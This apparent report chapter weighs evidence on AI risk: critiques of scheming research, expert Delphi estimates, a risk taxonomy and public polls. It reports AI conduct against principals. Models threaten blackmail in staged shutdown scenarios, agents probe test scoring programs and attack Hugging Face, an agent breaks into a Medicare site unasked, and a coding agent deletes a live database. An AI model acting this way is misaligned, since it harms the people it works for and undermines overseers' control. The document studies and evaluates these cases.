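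The result comes from one run of one model, and safety training might reduce the tendency in a released product. But it fits METR's finding that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test's scoring program worked. The experiment adds evidence, unavailable from the records of the attack, that training can produce such behaviour.

### Lessons from ape language research

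*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming", which it defines as the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and some people took this as a newly invented word. She might equally have been naming the water and then the bird. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made. According to Summerfield and colleagues, ape-language researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They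 see a risk of the same mistakes in research on scheming by AI systems.

The criticism of language applies clearly to *Agentic Misalignment*. A passage in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* attributes the harmful behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and compares the models to a trusted employee who turns against a company. A plainer account would be that the models wrote out the options, including the likely effect of a threat, and then wrote the threat. As with the word "goal", the company faces the same problem under either description.

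The complaint about anecdotes is fair to retellings of the TaskRabbit test that treat one striking exchange as a finding. It is less fair to the blackmail experiment, which had many runs per model and a comparison condition, and so provides stronger evidence than a single remark by Washoe. Højmark and colleagues also partly meet the demand for theory. They stated in advance how a reward-seeking model would behave differently from a helpful one, so their experiment could have counted against the idea.

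Staging is harder to defend, because if researchers keep adjusting a scenario until models misbehave, a high rate of misbehavior partly reflects their skill at writing scenarios. A defender can answer that car crash tests are also staged and still find real faults. But engineers choose the speed and angle of the crash from records of real accidents, and researchers have no comparable record of how often an AI agent working in an office discovers both an affair and a plan to shut it down.

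The strongest reply comes from events after *Lessons from a Chimp* appeared. In the Medicare breach, which nobody staged, an agent with a harmless research task got into a government website. The breach shows that agents can take harmful steps nobody requested, even outside scenarios written to provoke them, though it doesn't show that the agent was scheming.

### From a test rate to ordinary use

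How often a harm happens depends on how often the dangerous conditions arise and how models behave in them. Suppose that agents complete a billion tasks a year, and that one task in 10 million combines a threat to the agent, a secret it could use and no good alternative. If agents resort to blackmail in 96 per cent of those tasks, there will be 96 cases a year. If one task in 10,000 meets those conditions, there will be 96,000. The 96 per cent figure comes from the experiment's results for two particular models, but nobody has measured how often such tasks occur.

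Velez and colleagues came closest to measuring both parts, because they recorded how often the covert argument came up as well as its effect. Their estimate for ordinary use is therefore much smaller than the effect of a single open conversation. To study agents in a similar way, researchers would have to search records of normal work, most of them held by AI companies, for conflicts, threats and chances to misbehave.

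The severity of these harms is just as uncertain. No real executive received a threat, and one who did might give in, ignore it or call the police. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations in loneliness over two weeks could grow over ten years or disappear as people adjust, and no trial has lasted long enough to show which. Anyone deciding now how dangerous AI is must therefore rely partly on judgment, and experts disagree widely.

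## Surveys of experts and the public

When there are too few records and experiments to measure a danger, governments and companies often ask experts to estimate it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI specialists in 37 countries for such estimates using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, panelists see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This clears up misunderstandings without pressuring anyone to agree with the most senior panelist.

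The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. They considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI whose workings people can't explain.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Suppose an expert put 10 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 30 on substantial, 25 on severe and 20 on catastrophic. That answer gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

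The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. If organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards, the average estimate was above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks. If organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", it stayed above 10 per cent for five risks and was at least 5 per cent for all 24.

### Risks with and without an AI's own aims

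The definitions the experts saw let readers compare risks that require an AI to have its own aims with risks that do not.

| Risk | Does it require an AI with its own aims? | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Not necessarily | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | No, people use the AI | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | No | 18.0% | 11% |
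| Misalignment | Yes | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | No | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | No | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" comes first partly because the category is so broad. It covers abilities such as deception and hacking, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction, so the estimate can't show how much of the danger depends on an AI's aims.

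The order of the other risks is uncertain too. The margin of error for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, so their lead over misalignment could be due to chance. But the panel did not think that a catastrophe requires an AI with its own aims. It gave a 12.8 per cent chance even to false information, which the study defines as spread inadvertently by AI systems. The experts would have little reason to change that figure or the one for weapons if developers could guarantee that no AI would ever have its own aims.

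Saeri and colleagues also let every expert choose up to three risks that most concerned them, including ones outside their own field. Experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8 per cent), followed by concentration of power (23.5 per cent) and deliberate disinformation (22.1 per cent). If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. The leading risk received about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

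### Experts on whether AI has "its own goals"

The study's full name for misalignment is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Under this definition, people may introduce the behaviour while designing or training the system, for instance by rewarding the wrong thing. Some of the experts objected to the name. One blamed the harm on "human values imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has any goals of its own.

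Another expert called this kind of objection "the most inflexibly anthropomorphic interpretation" of agency. The expert's example was a coding agent that deletes part of a company's live database, much as Replit's agent did to Jason Lemkin. The agent was probably working on one item in a checklist it had written for a person's task. "That's still an AI goal", the expert wrote, and it conflicts with what the person wanted. The same mistake in a national database of airline passengers would cause chaos.

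These two experts agree that an AI system can do harm that nobody asked for, but disagree about whether to call the result it was working toward its own goal. Others on the panel also disagreed about the danger. One doubted that AI tools could create their own goals yet, or that companies would release one that could. Another expected a lot of moderate damage, rather than one disaster, from many narrow systems each told to maximise something like profit or user engagement.

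The wording may have affected the estimates. For example, two experts might both expect an agent to wipe an airline database in 2029, but one might count this as misalignment because they think the AI is pursuing its own goal, while the other counts it under unreliable systems because they consider it a malfunction. Their estimates for misalignment would then differ even though they predict the same event.

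The panel mostly agreed on who should prevent the harm. For nearly all the risks, experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. They would therefore agree with James Lewis that responsibility lies with people, but would not conclude from this that the software is safe. One dissenter wanted to hold users more responsible than developers, arguing that if manufacturers were held responsible for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives.

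### How the definition of harm shaped the answers

Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale partly from CSET's harm framework. The scale covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, discrimination, privacy and democratic norms. None of them covers harm to an AI system, although the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient was one of the 24 risks. For that risk, the researchers instructed experts to adapt the human rights column to AI.

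Many experts found this risk difficult to rate, and they didn't all rate the same thing. Some considered the suffering of AI systems, while others considered the damage people might do by wrongly believing that a system can suffer. One expert was more than 99.999 per cent sure that the risk would come to nothing, but thought that otherwise it might cause far more suffering than all factory farming to date. That view was hard to record on the scale, because its top level covers everything from a million deaths upwards. The scale also didn't directly include harm to animals. The risk received low ratings. Saeri and colleagues left these out of their main charts and warned readers not to take them to mean that the risk is unimportant.

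Experts may also have imagined very different harms at the same level. The top level, "catastrophic", includes both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss. Treating these as equal values a life at $100,000, far less than American regulators do when they weigh a safety rule's benefits against its cost. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, also at the top level, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

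Some participants seem to have counted losses that build up gradually. One argued that nothing could keep the worldwide cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. Fraud costing $20 billion a year would reach that total by 2030 without any single disaster. This would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, which requires a single incident. During testing, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that each year. The change left a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels, where a $50 billion loss would fall.

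Another participant asked whether the survey meant absolute harm or harm compared with a world without AI. They gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some groups of patients look healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants and some die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. The formula causes deaths compared with a perfect test but might save lives compared with no test. The survey did not specify a baseline, so experts could have given different ratings even if they agreed about every death.

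### Beliefs and frequencies

Nobody can check a 21.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe from 2025 to 2030 against a record of outcomes, because that period happens only once. With a good weather forecaster, one can count the days given a 20 per cent chance of rain and find that it rained on about 20 out of 100. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They use 10 per cent as a convenient reference point and warn that slightly different wording on the scale could move a risk across it.

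The study also warns against combining the figures. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. But if a single event, such as a war over AI, would set off all 18, the chance would be only 10 per cent. The study did not ask the experts for an overall probability.

An average can hide disagreement too. If eight experts out of ten put a risk at 5 per cent and two put it at 90, the average is 22 per cent, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no past cases, such as misalignment.

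The choice of panel may have pushed the estimates up. The participants specialise in AI risk, some of them volunteered, and they rated the risks they work on. In earlier research, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths rather than one million, which explains at least part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a loose standard that even estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would meet.

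The figures for safeguards need similar care because the survey described the safeguards only briefly, to avoid steering the answers. One expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another strict licensing. The experts also answered months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and some might give different estimates now.

### Sorting risks by cause

The study's 24 categories come from a database that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built at MIT from other people's lists of AI risks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The researchers classify each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release.

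They call an outcome intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. This differs from intent in law, because it doesn't require a state of mind. Applied to cases like those in earlier sections, the codes would plausibly be:

| Case | Cause | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster has a chatbot write a fake invoice | Human | Intentional |
| A chatbot misplaces a decimal point in a dose | AI | Unintentional |
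| An agent breaks into a website to get the figures it needs | AI | Intentional |
| A lonely user and a flattering chatbot reinforce a delusion | Other | Unintentional |

In the latest version, AI is the cause of 42 per cent of the risks and humans are the cause of 38 per cent. The remaining 21 per cent arise from humans and AI together or have no clear cause (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). Intentional and unintentional outcomes account for 35 per cent each, and the sources leave the rest unclear. About 62 per cent of the risks occur after release and 13 per cent before it.

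These are shares of the risks people have written about, so they don't show how often AI causes harm. If a new document lists 40 kinds of fraud, the human share rises even if nobody commits more fraud. The shares have changed as the database has grown. In an earlier version described by MIT Sloan, AI caused 51 per cent of the risks and humans caused 34 per cent. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a single update that added nine documents and about 200 categories of risk.

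Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not record how likely or severe each risk is, and that many risks come from people and AI interacting. The Medicare breach could be classified as caused by AI, because the agent found its own way in, or by humans, because OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards. The database is more useful for finding gaps in coverage. Only 3 per cent of the documents cover the welfare of AI systems, and 7 per cent cover risks from many agents interacting, which contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

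### What the public fears

The public seems to share the experts' emphasis on misuse. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of American adults worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worry more about AI agents doing so autonomously. But many who chose misuse may fear both. In the same September poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

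Many people also see more familiar harms from AI. In a Fox News poll of voters in April, reported by Balara (2026), 63 per cent said AI hurts privacy and 56 per cent said it hurts job creation in the United States. Only 30 per cent said it hurts their own lives, while 26 per cent said it helps. People may be relying on the news to judge how AI affects the country but on experience to judge how it affects them, or they may expect losses that haven't reached them yet. Chapman University's survey of American fears found that people are more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

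The wording of a question makes a large difference. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34 per cent expect more good than harm. Gallup asked a similar question in 2026 but let people answer that the harm and good are equal. In that poll, 52 per cent chose equal, 39 per cent more harm and 9 per cent more good. Pessimists outnumber optimists by about three to two in the first poll and by more than four to one in the second. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found the same effect, though in all five more people were negative than positive.

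Fear also varies with politics and place. In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups live with the same AI systems, so something else must explain the difference, such as where people get their news or whom they trust to regulate companies. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that an international Gallup study found more fear of the future in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day. Using AI doesn't seem to reassure people, though a comparison between countries can't show that using it frightens them.

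### What opinion can establish

Opinion is better evidence about which harms count than about how likely they are. Whether lost privacy is a serious harm depends partly on how much people mind losing it, which a poll can measure. Voters worry about losing privacy and jobs, and SB 53's definition of catastrophe leaves out both losses, which gives legislators a reason to address them in other laws. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64 per cent, a finding that is also useful to a government deciding how much risk its citizens will accept. But a majority can overlook losses that fall on a few people, such as the Dutch parents who had to repay childcare benefits because they were falsely accused of fraud.

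A poll can't show that an AI system will threaten human survival, however many people expect it to. Most respondents have no special knowledge of the subject. Experts know more, and Saeri and colleagues published many of the experts' reasons, so readers can judge the arguments as well as see how many experts agree. Agreement among experts is still weak evidence if they have all read the same few papers, or if people who find AI frightening are more likely to specialize in its risks.

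A record of accurate predictions would be better evidence, but the panel's estimates will be hard to check even in 2030. They imply that, without new safeguards, at least two of the 24 risks would become catastrophic on average (18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1). If none does, the experts may still have been right, because the risks could be linked so that most of them happen together or not at all. Governments have also added safeguards since the survey, beginning with SB 53 in January 2026, so the scenario without them no longer applies. The lower levels of the scale offer a better test because losses of more than $1 million happen often enough to count, provided that people can agree on which of them AI caused.
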